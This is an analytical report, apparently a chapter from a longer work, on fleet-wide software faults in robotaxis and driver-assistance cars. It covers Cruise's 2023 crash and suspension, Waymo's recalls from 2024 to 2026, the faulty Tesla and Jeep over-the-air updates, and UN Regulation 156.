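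Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, and concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. But in a November 2024 agreement with the US Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It said the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's other driverless cars could respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and that the company's silence about the dragging had made it harder to judge their safety. Vogt phoned the head of the DMV to ask for an alternative to suspension, without success. Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver.

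The order did not apply in Arizona or Texas, but two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. It told NHTSA that it wanted to consider how to earn the public's trust. Stanford CIS objected to the company's talk of "rebuilding" trust because the word implied that Cruise had once earned it.

Cruise then recalled the collision software in all 950 driverless units. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted on 2 November, declared the software defective. The affected software dated back to October 2021. Cruise had already written a fix that it said would have kept the car still on 2 October. According to NHTSA, the company had sent the fix to its supervised test cars as an over-the-air update and would repair the driverless cars before they returned to service.

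Vogt resigned. Cruise also dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a news report that Cruise paid the injured woman more than $8 million. The official penalties were smaller, with $112,500 paid to settle with the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000.

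In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash alone does not explain the decision. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Cruise had lost more than $700 million in the third quarter of 2023, which ended two days before the crash. But a company with no passengers and no permit for driverless cars in its home state was harder to defend as an investment. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, its *ODI Resume* (2025) noted that Cruise had ceased operations.

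### The fault and the withdrawal

Every driverless Cruise car had the defect, but the defect did not take them off the road together. Cruise estimated that it could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If all 950 cars had each driven 100 miles a day, the fleet would have covered 95,000 miles a day and had such a collision about once every three and a half months at the higher rate, or once every three years at the lower one. The defect alone would have caused separate injuries on different streets, much as the fault in Uber's cars might have.

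The estimate came from Cruise and may be optimistic. By its own count, the company had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. At a rate of one such collision per 10 million miles, it would have had about a 39 percent chance of at least one by then; at one per 100 million miles, the chance would have been about 5 percent. A single crash can't establish the rate, and a fleet with many rare faults will eventually encounter one. Even if the true rate were one per million miles, the collisions would be about ten days apart on average.

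The cars stopped together because people decided that they should. This is a form of coupling, since one car's failure affected all the others, but it was slow and left room for choice. The DMV acted 22 days after the crash and could have chosen a milder measure, as it had in August, when it told Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. Managers can also bring cars back to the garage in an orderly way, whereas a failed server may leave them wherever they are.

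The withdrawal can reasonably be seen as a safeguard. Each car had a known fault that could injure someone, and parking all of them removed the danger at once. Makers of ordinary cars cannot do this, because owners keep driving until they have the repair done. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that Cruise or GM owned all the cars, so there were no outside owners to notify. Passengers could travel another way, and Waymo, a rival company with different software, kept running in San Francisco. Koopman thinks Cruise should have stopped the fleet itself on 3 October, as Uber had done the day after Tempe, and that this might have earned it some credit with regulators.

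The withdrawal may also show that Cruise depended too heavily on one design. A bus company that finds a fault in one model can keep its other models running, but Cruise had nothing else to send out. Doubt about one car in San Francisco applied equally to every car in Arizona and Texas. This disrupted few people's travel in 2023, because few relied on robotaxis. In a city that relied on one company's cars, the same precaution could remove much of the transport overnight. Vogt was unwilling to stop even 950 cars, and in such a city both managers and regulators would have a strong reason to hesitate.

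Both arguments are sound, and the second limits the first, because a safeguard is less useful if people are afraid to use it. But a shared design explains only part of what happened to Cruise. Within a month the company had an over-the-air update that could correct the collision software, but the update could not restore its permits, and the driverless cars did not return. The DMV's complaint about the briefings would have applied even if every car had been different, because one company held the permits for all of them.

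## Waymo's recalls, 2024 to 2026: the same fault in every car

Cruise took its 950 driverless cars off the road after one crash and never brought them back. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has corrected its faults while most of its cars kept running. Between February 2024 and November 2026 it filed eight recalls with NHTSA, each covering every driverless car with the affected software. The number of cars rose from 444 to 4,488 in that time. If each car still drives about as far as before, a fault that is just as rare per mile now occurs ten times as often.

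The details of the first six recalls come from Waymo's filings, and the details of the two in November 2026 come from press reports. The number of cars comes from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and the filing date comes from The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The count of closed-lane incidents and the date of the hand-signal crash are less certain because they come from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filings on the car website AutoSpies.

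| Filed | Cars | What triggers the fault | Known incidents | Injuries | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Feb 2024 | 444 | A vehicle on tow at an angle, partly in another lane | 2 collisions on 11 Dec 2023 | None | Software, 20 Dec 2023 to 12 Jan 2024 |
| 10 June 2024 | 672 | A pole standing within the roadway | 1 collision on 21 May 2024 | None | Software and map, by 6 June 2024 |
| 12 May 2025 | 1,212 | Gates, chains and similar barriers | 16 collisions, Dec 2022 to Dec 2024 | None | Software, 7 Nov to 26 Dec 2024 |
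| 10 Dec 2025 | 3,067 | A school bus stopped with its lights flashing or stop arm out | 12 traffic citations, Sept to Nov 2025; no collisions | None | Software, 5 to 17 Nov 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | A flooded lane on a faster road | 1 car drove on into water on 20 April 2026 | None reported | Limits on where and when cars drive, from 20 April 2026; permanent remedy to follow |
| 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | A freeway work zone | At least 13 entries, April and May 2026 | None reported | Software, 16 to 29 June 2026, and new operating procedures |
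| 19 Nov 2026 | 4,488 | A closed freeway lane | 11 incidents, 1 Oct to 9 Nov 2026 | None | No freeway trips; software to follow |
| 19 Nov 2026 | 4,488 | Police directing traffic by hand | 1 collision on 8 May 2026 | None reported | Software, mid-Sept to 6 Nov 2026 |

### What a recall means when one company owns every car

Ordinary carmakers recall cars by writing to the owners and asking them to take the cars to a dealer. Waymo owns all its cars and has no dealers, so it checks its records to see which software each car runs and sends the corrected version over the air. In five of the eight recalls, every car had the correction before Waymo filed the recall report. In the recall concerning gates and chains, Waymo finished the update in December 2024 and filed the report in May 2025.

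The law requires the filing anyway. In a letter about the gates recall, NHTSA reminded Waymo that manufacturers may not sell a car with a known safety defect until they have repaired it, and that progress reports are due for eight quarters. Waymo sells no cars, so the ban on sales probably matters little to it. The filing is more useful as a public, dated account of what went wrong and when Waymo believed it had fixed the problem. Regulators can compare that account with what the cars do afterwards.

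The form also has a field for the percentage of recalled items that have the defect. Waymo entered 100 percent in all six filings from February 2024 to June 2026. This figure measures how many of the recalled cars contain the fault, not how often the fault causes trouble. Copies of a program are identical, so a fault in one is in all of them, whereas a maker that recalls airbags may expect only some of the batch to be bad. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* presented Waymo's figure as a defect rate that regulators had estimated, which could suggest that every car had malfunctioned.

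The utility-pole recall shows how a fault can be in every car and still do almost nothing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold before a car could hit a pole:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The software had given the pole a low "damage score", presumably a rating of how much harm a collision would do.
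- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have avoided anyway.

On 21 May 2024 one car met all four conditions in an alley in Phoenix. It was pulling over at low speed with nobody on board when it hit a wooden pole. The other 671 cars could have done the same in that alley, but none was pulling over there. The recall covered software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have been present for two years before any car hit a pole.

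### Slow faults and sudden clusters

A fault shared by every car in a fleet is hard to notice when it is rarely triggered and the cars are widely scattered. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the agency asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates and chains between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later told it about nine more. That makes 16 collisions in two years, or about one every seven weeks. Individually, each was a minor collision with a barrier in which nobody was hurt. NHTSA saw the pattern by comparing incident reports and opened an investigation in May 2024. Waymo wrote that it had already noticed the problem and was working on updates.

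On 11 December 2023, the fault behind the towed-truck recall caused two Waymo cars to hit the same pickup in Phoenix, several minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards while driving straight along a turning lane, and the pickup hung at an angle behind it, partly in the next lane. Waymo's software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go, and the front left corner of the first car hit it. The tow truck didn't stop, and the second car came up behind the pickup and hit it too. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo reported that both impacts were at low relative speeds and injured nobody.

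Waymo called this arrangement of vehicles exceptionally rare, and it was probably right. But that doesn't tell us how a car will behave when it meets such a truck. Once one Waymo car had hit the pickup, there was good reason to expect that the next would too. Two human drivers would have differed in attention, eyesight and habits, and the second might well have steered round it. The two Waymo collisions aren't independent evidence, because both cars met the same truck and had the same fault.

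Neither car affected the other. Like the F-22 jets at the date line, they had the same fault and met the same trigger.

A company could, in principle, protect the second car, because it can know within seconds where the first one had a collision and send others a different way. But a few minutes gives people little time to do that, and in Phoenix the hazard was itself moving. A warning should be more practical when the hazard stays in one place for hours, such as a flood or a work zone, though more cars will also reach it. For example, if a robotaxi reaches a closed lane every ten minutes and each one enters it, about six will have driven in if staff take an hour to notice and block the road on the map.

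### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but did not stop. Waymo described the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and TTNews identified the city. Waymo had no software fix ready, so that day it used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its 3,791 driverless cars could operate. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

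No dealer network could have acted on thousands of cars within a day. But the restriction left the fault in place, so the company had to keep the cars away from water, which required knowing in advance where the water would be.

A storm in Atlanta exposed this weakness a month later. Waymo told reporters that streets had flooded before the weather service sent out a flash flood advisory. One car needed recovery and "a handful" of others got held up, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was in one that got stuck three times:

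- The car tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. A remote worker had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It jerked and stopped for five to ten minutes, then got out by itself.
- Under a bridge it chose the lane with more water, and again a remote worker had to reverse it.

Her usual 20-minute trip took two and a half hours, and she finished it in an Uber with a human driver. Before she switched, remote workers twice had to move the car themselves. That probably takes longer than answering a question, and it happens just when the workers are likely to be needed for other cars.

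Waymo stopped service in six cities, including Atlanta, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). CBS News' *Waymos back on Atlanta roads after severe weather led to suspended service* reported that the cars returned to Atlanta after about a week.

On Wednesday 18 November 2026, 2.31 inches of rain fell on the centre of San Francisco, where the average for the whole of November is 2.6 inches. Waymo had been watching the storm for hours and had already reduced the number of cars on the road. At least five still got stuck in flooded streets, according to the mayor, Daniel Lurie. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) describes three of them. One stopped at Oak and Cole Streets in the lane with the least water, blocking traffic that could otherwise have got through. Another broke down on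 Bayshore Boulevard. Amy Gutiérrez, a passenger in a third, sat for half an hour at Fell Street and Masonic Avenue while other drivers honked, until remote staff moved the car into the right-hand lane.

Waymo paused its service in San Francisco, the middle of the peninsula and the South Bay shortly after 11 am and resumed it the next morning. Five cars is a small number compared with the hundreds Waymo was operating in the city by the end of 2025. The smaller fleet and the pause probably helped keep the number low.

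The evidence that the flood remedy had failed is mixed. The recall concerned cars that kept driving into water on faster roads, whereas several of the cars in San Francisco stopped on ordinary city streets and did not continue. Stopping is the right response to water of unknown depth, but a car that stops in the only passable lane blocks everyone behind it. A correction that makes every car more cautious about water could cause more of these blockages in a citywide flood.

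Waymo paused its Bay Area service before the next storm, at 4 am on Monday 23 November, ahead of the main rain. The company cited storm forecasts, public safety advisories and king tides, the highest tides of the year, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Lurie said the city had been discussing the forecast with Waymo for several days. By the time the pause began, forecasters expected less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, though the city still feared coastal flooding. Waymo had taken a similar precaution on 25 December 2025, after a flash flood warning.

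Pausing service in advance replaces a few unpredictable stoppages with one complete, orderly one, and the cars wait in depots instead of at junctions. The November pause caused little disruption because the mayor was already asking people to avoid unnecessary travel. Still, every Waymo in the region stopped serving passengers at the same hour, although none had yet failed. A bus company can keep its routes on high ground running and let each driver judge the road ahead, but Waymo concluded that it could not safely leave that judgment to its cars.

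### Freeway work zones

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 entries into work zones by Waymo cars, 12 of them on just two days. On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned work zone. Five more cars did much the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

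Waymo said this happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the work zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The second failure is a little like Cruise's pullover, because in both cases a manoeuvre meant to avoid one danger led to another.

Nobody reported an injury, but workers and passengers were clearly in danger. Elliot Slade, who was riding with his fiancée in May, told CBS News that their car sped up in a work zone while police chased it. He said he had thought they were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The car eventually exited the freeway into a residential area.

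On 19 May Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips while it looked for the causes. It began installing new software on 16 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had it. The new version was better at recognising work zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures more reliably and to use remote assistance more if a car entered one.

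Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Public freeway rides resumed on 29 July in Phoenix, as Holt (2026) reported at the time in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Miami were to follow. On 30 July, Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected Bay Area freeway rides within days. The month between the first freeway operations and the first public rides presumably gave Waymo time to test the correction without paying passengers.

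The correction did not keep the cars out of work zones for long. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. AutoSpies lists three more closed-lane incidents on 9 November.

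California's DMV, which had suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, then barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November. The DMV gave that date itself, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) explains that it imposed the restriction by amending Waymo's permit. A Waymo spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company suspended its freeway rides on Wednesday of that week, the same day as the ban, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) and Infobae both put the order on the day before the storm, which would be 17 November, but that was the day the news came out.

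The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesperson stressed that the cars had kept entering work zones despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after the incidents of 18 May, according to *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones* (Popa, 2026). The order stands until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

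The order was much narrower than the one against Cruise. Waymo's cars could still use ordinary streets, where the company was providing more than half a million trips a week. The DMV has authority only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It had good reason to, since a car in Phoenix has the same trouble with cones as a car in Burlingame. As with Cruise, people recognized that a fault found in one city applied in others, but this time they stopped only the kind of driving that had gone wrong.

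### How well the corrections held

Three of the older remedies seem to have worked, since none of the faults involving tow trucks, poles or gates has led to a second recall. This is only moderate evidence for the tow-truck and pole remedies, because the triggers are so rare that an imperfect correction could go unnoticed for years. Waymo began correcting the tow-truck fault nine days after the collisions and finished within about a month. It took 16 days to correct the fault that led a car into the pole.

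Sending an update takes less time than finding the fault, writing new software and testing it, and every car still has the fault until that work is done. The crash behind the hand-signal recall happened on 8 May 2026, at a junction where police were directing traffic. A Waymo car stopped when an officer told it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, six months after the crash. Losing sight of an officer is not unusual, so other cars may have met much the same situation in the meantime, even if none crashed.

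The school-bus remedy is harder to judge. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After an update in late summer 2025, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind or beside a stopped school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo distributed a correction between 5 and 17 November, as it recorded in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo had told it of software updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not yet have received the correction.

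A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reported the agency's reason, which was that "a majority of incidents" had come after the remedy date. But the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and the inquiry opened about a year after the correction. If there had been 12 incidents in those two months and 13 in the following year, most would have come after the correction, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by about four fifths. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per mile would have fallen further.

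Those numbers are only an illustration, and the real reduction could be much smaller. Later incidents might also have a different cause that the correction was not meant to address. Either way, some cars were still passing stopped school buses after Waymo had told NHTSA that all 3,067 cars had the remedy.

The evidence against the freeway remedy is stronger. Waymo listed 13 entries into work zones over 38 days in April and May. If AutoSpies has summarised the later filing correctly, there were 11 closed-lane incidents over 40 days in October and November. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and the number of freeway miles in each period is unknown. The rate per mile may have improved. But nothing in these figures suggests that the June software solved the problem, and Waymo filed a new recall before its remedy was available.

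Whether a remedy held may depend on how much the trigger varies. Poles and chains look much the same everywhere, but work zones differ in their signs, cones, lighting and layout, and crews rearrange them from night to night. Waymo said it had used simulation and testing during the summer break to improve the cars' reactions, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. Such tests are good evidence that a car can now handle the work zones engineers have already seen, but weaker evidence that it can handle a new one, a limit they share with Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash.

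This limits the advantage of correcting every car at once. A good correction makes the whole fleet safer within days or weeks, but an incomplete one returns every car to the hazard with the remaining fault and leaves the company too confident in its cars. Waymo resumed freeway driving gradually, starting in Phoenix, but a gradual return reveals a remaining fault only if the cars encounter enough difficult work zones.

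Restricting where the cars drive has been more dependable than new software, at least on freeways. A car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a freeway work zone, however poorly it recognises cones. This works because Waymo knows exactly where the freeways are, but it did not know exactly where Atlanta would flood. The water there arrived before the warning, and some cars were still in its path despite the restriction Waymo had sent to the whole fleet.

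## Software updates that introduced faults: Tesla in 2021 and Jeep in 2025

Waymo used over-the-air updates to remove faults from its cars. An update can also introduce a fault into cars that were driving properly, as happened at Tesla in October 2021 and at Jeep in October 2025. These were privately owned cars with human drivers rather than robotaxis, but each company sent one piece of software to thousands of cars over the air, much as a robotaxi company does, and then had to withdraw it.

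### From testing to rollback

Engineers normally test new software first in simulation, often on situations that real cars have recorded, and then on a bench with the same type of computer the car uses. Employees then drive test cars running the software. These tests keep most bad updates from reaching the public, but they mainly reveal faults in situations that someone thought to include.

The company can then release the update to a few cars before the rest, which software engineers call a canary release. If a fault shows up during this trial, it affects only those cars. If p is the chance that the fault appears in one car on one day, and the trial covers n car-days, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault that appears once in 1,000 car-days, a trial with 50 cars has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it in two days, and would need 60 days to reach 95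 percent.

Some faults are too rare to find quickly with a small group of cars. Cruise estimated that its collision software could cause a serious injury at most once every 10 million miles. Fifty cars each driving 100 miles a day would take more than five years to cover that distance.

During the trial, the company monitors signs of trouble such as hard braking, computer restarts, calls for remote assistance and complaints. Comparing the updated cars with cars on the old version over the same days helps, because weather and traffic affect both groups. If nothing looks wrong, the company widens the release in steps. A pause at each step gives slower faults time to appear. If the update fixes a safety fault, though, the cars still waiting for it continue to have that fault.

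If an update seems faulty, the company can cancel it for cars that have not installed it, turn off one feature remotely, or restore the previous version. Many cars keep the old software in a second area of memory, which makes this last step, called rollback, easier. Rollback shortens the time that cars spend with a fault but does not reduce the number of cars that received it. It also brings back any faults in the old version, and a car that will not start or connect may not be able to receive the rollback.

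### Tesla and Jeep compared

Most of the figures below come from the companies' recall filings with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) for Tesla and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) for Jeep. The timing of Jeep's release and withdrawal of the update comes from Bell's *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* (2025), which relies partly on a dealer notice that someone posted online.

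| | Tesla, release 10.3 | Jeep Wrangler 4xe |
|---|---|---|
| Cars recalled in the US | 11,728 | 24,238 |
| Release | Late on Saturday 23 October 2021 | Friday 10 October 2025 |
| First reports | The next morning | The same day |
| Withdrawal | Within hours of the first reports | By Saturday evening, 11 October |
| Remedy | New software from Monday 25 October | Previous version restored from Saturday evening; final remedy to follow |
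| Reports to the company | 39 by 27 October | 235 records by 14 October, from all countries |
| Known crashes or injuries | None | None by 15 October |

Release 10.3 was a version of Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance system that Tesla was testing with a limited group of owners. The system handled some driving tasks, but Tesla said it did not make a car autonomous (Claims Journal, 2021).

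Teslas have one mode that uses the cameras to guard the parked car and another that keeps it ready for its owner to summon. In both modes, one of two onboard chips goes into a low-power sleep. With the new release, the two chips could lose contact when the car woke up. The programs that interpret video on the affected chip then ran unevenly and sometimes calculated a negative speed for other vehicles, presumably as if those vehicles were approaching. This could trigger a false collision warning or sudden emergency braking, and a driver behind might then hit the Tesla.

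The fault fits the pattern Perrow described, because few people would expect a parking feature to affect emergency braking. It was not hard to find once Tesla looked for it. By Sunday evening Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a correction. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. When Tesla first filed the recall on 29 October, it told NHTSA that all but 17 of the cars had the correction.

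In the meantime, Tesla had switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on affected cars. This stopped the false alarms but also removed protection against real collisions, much as Uber had done in Tempe by switching off Volvo's emergency braking. The trade-off was probably reasonable for a day or so, since each Tesla had a driver who could brake.

Tesla had in a sense staged the release, because most of its customers were not in the trial group, but nearly 12,000 cars is a large first step. The 39 reports amount to about one for every 300 cars. At that rate, a trial with 100 cars over the same weekend would have had roughly a 28 percent chance of producing at least one report, and a trial with 1,000 cars about a 96 percent chance. Owners don't report every false alarm, so data from the cars could have revealed the fault in a smaller group.

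Jeep's update was meant to correct the software in the telematics box, which handles the car's wireless communication. In the Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, a separate computer controls the petrol and electric power. After the update, incomplete communication between the telematics box and this computer could make the computer reset. If that happened while the car was moving, the wheels could lose power without warning.

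On internet forums, owners soon described sudden power losses and tows to dealers. One of them told Hurd (2025), who wrote *Jeep Wrangler 4xe Owners Still Waiting for Answers*, that her car had shut off in the street five times within two blocks. She said this happened after the weekend, when Jeep had already begun sending out the rollback. The rollback installed itself, but Bell reported that a car had to be switched on for at least ten minutes in an area with good mobile coverage. Hurd found that many owners were still without their cars a week after the update. Owners also could not tell which version they had, because the version number on the screen stayed the same.

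Jeep's engineers withdrew the update before the company recognised a safety defect. Chrysler, which makes Jeeps, opened its safety investigation on 14 October. NHTSA phoned that day to report more than 200 complaints. Canada had a separate recall of 1,707 cars, according to *Jeep High Voltage Recall #2025571* (2025). The company was still developing a final remedy in late November, according to *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025).

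Both companies released their updates at or near a weekend, and both withdrew them within about a day. Bell thought the Friday release had probably made Jeep's problem worse, because the trouble appeared over the weekend, outside working hours. Some owners wrote on social media that their dealers did not know the update was the cause.

The drivers did a good deal to limit the harm. A driver whose car brakes for no reason can press the accelerator, and one who loses power can often coast to the side. Jeep owners also had to accept the update on a screen, which probably spread the installations over time. A robotaxi company can update every car in one night, and its cars have no drivers to compensate for faults. But the company owns the cars, can monitor their data continuously, and can keep them in the depot until it has restored the old software.

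### Fast updates and weaker testing

Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Cruise's pullover, doubts that fast updates make up for poor software. In *OTA updates won't save buggy autonomous vehicle software*, a post on his blog Safe Autonomy, he describes a moral hazard in which a company that can fix a disappointing update with another has less reason to spend time getting the first one right. He quotes Florian Rohde, a former manager of validation at Tesla, who saw a "mindset that you can fix fast so you can take a higher risk".

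Koopman accepts that companies might get away with this in cars with human drivers, but he thinks it might fail in driverless cars, where no driver is responsible for safety. Release 10.3 fits his argument fairly well. The fault was common enough for reports to arrive overnight, so a modest trial would probably have caught it. Tesla also tested its correction for only one night. The correction seems to have worked, since all 39 reports came from the first two days.

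A fault does more damage the longer it stays in the cars. If a fault causes one crash per 10,000 car-days, a fleet of 4,000 cars will have a crash every two and a half days. That adds up to about three crashes if a correction takes a week to reach all the cars, and about 70 if it takes six months. In *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment*, Bhattacharjee and Shi (2025) regard over-the-air updates as necessary for large driverless fleets, whose software has to keep changing for the cars to stay safe.

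Another Tesla braking problem provides some evidence for this reply. NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2022 into unexpected slowing in 695,000 cars and closed it in July 2026 because drivers had faced little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had released a software update in early 2022. NHTSA counted 300 reports when it opened the inquiry, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the closure, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). The fall is large enough that the update probably helped, though owners may simply have tired of complaining.

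A second inquiry covered about 2.59 million Teslas with a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. Some had hit parked cars, garage doors or gates at low speed. NHTSA also closed this inquiry after Tesla had released several updates, though CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* adds that the agency did not rule out a defect. Neither problem had caused much injury, so these cases provide little evidence of how many serious crashes fast updates prevent.

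The two sides are partly talking about different faults. Testing and small trials work best against faults that appear often, while fast correction is most valuable against rare faults that no affordable trial would reveal. A company that relies on fast correction for common faults is making its customers do the testing, and even a correction issued within hours doesn't protect people who ride before it is installed.

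### Tesla's Autopilot recall

The argument for fast correction also assumes that the correction works. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, because the steering feature's controls might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing it. No new release had introduced this problem, and the recall covered every version of the feature before the remedy, in cars built as early as 2012. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. Tesla stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it did not agree with the agency's analysis but was recalling the cars to settle the investigation.

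The remedy was an update with larger alerts and stricter checks on the driver's attention. It also suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings. In April 2024, less than five months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate and announced it in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, reports 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy. In nine, the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip, and in five the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering while the speed control stayed on. NHTSA also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found that the remedy made no difference to when the driver warnings began. One part of the remedy, a simpler way to switch Autopilot on and off, was optional, and drivers could reverse it while driving.

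Twenty crashes do not show that the remedy failed, because nobody outside Tesla knew how far the cars had driven on Autopilot. NHTSA therefore asked for the mileage driven on Autopilot, with and without the remedy. The covered-camera test is better evidence because it does not depend on mileage, but it concerns only one weakness. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

The update was also slow to reach some cars. About 90 percent had it by the end of March 2024, and 98.8 percent by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). More than 23,000 cars still lacked the remedy two years after the recall. Waymo avoids that delay because it owns all its cars, but NHTSA later opened a similar inquiry into Waymo's school-bus remedy.

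### What UN Regulation 156 requires

Many countries, including those of the European Union, have rules about how carmakers manage updates. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) took effect on 22 January 2021. It forms part of type approval, in which an authority checks a model before the maker can sell it. The maker must have an audited system for managing software updates, and the authority assesses both the company and the vehicle, as itemis' *UNECE R156* explains. The main duties are these:

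- The maker must know which software version runs on which type of vehicle, and whether an update affects the approval.
- Before release, it must check that the update suits the cars it is going to, and whether it affects other systems that the car needs to operate safely.
- It must protect updates against tampering.
- For an over-the-air update, the car must have enough power to finish the installation, and the maker must tell the user about it. If driving during the installation would be unsafe, the maker must prevent it.
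- If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

Carmakers in the United States certify their own cars instead of seeking type approval, so the regulation did not govern the American Teslas and Jeeps. Its duty to check effects on other systems covers the kind of mistake Jeep made, when a change to the telematics box disturbed the hybrid controls. Stellantis, which owns Jeep, knew the regulation well. One of its certification experts had presented it at an industry symposium four years before the Jeep update, in *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* (Zastrow, 2021).

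Auditors can confirm that a company has a procedure for finding such interactions, but not that the procedure will find the next one. The duty to restore the old version concerns updates that fail to install, but the Tesla and Jeep updates installed successfully and caused trouble afterwards. None of these duties requires a company to send an update to a few cars first, although that step most directly limits how many people a bad update can hurt.

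### Updates in driverless fleets

No software update is publicly known to have made many cars in a driverless fleet drive dangerously at the same time. The closest case is Waymo's update of late summer 2025, which introduced a fault into its fleet. Some cars then drove past stopped school buses, but the violations occurred one at a time over several weeks, as separate cars met separate buses. Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled its software in July 2026 because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). That was also a latent fault shared across the fleet, but it is not known to have come from a recent update.

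Faulty updates are fairly common in ordinary cars. The Autopian lists cases of Rivian and Lucid owners reporting that updates had left their cars unusable. Robotaxi companies may have avoided the worst failures because they test and stage their updates more carefully, or because their fleets have been small and have not been on the road for long. They publish too little about their updates for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

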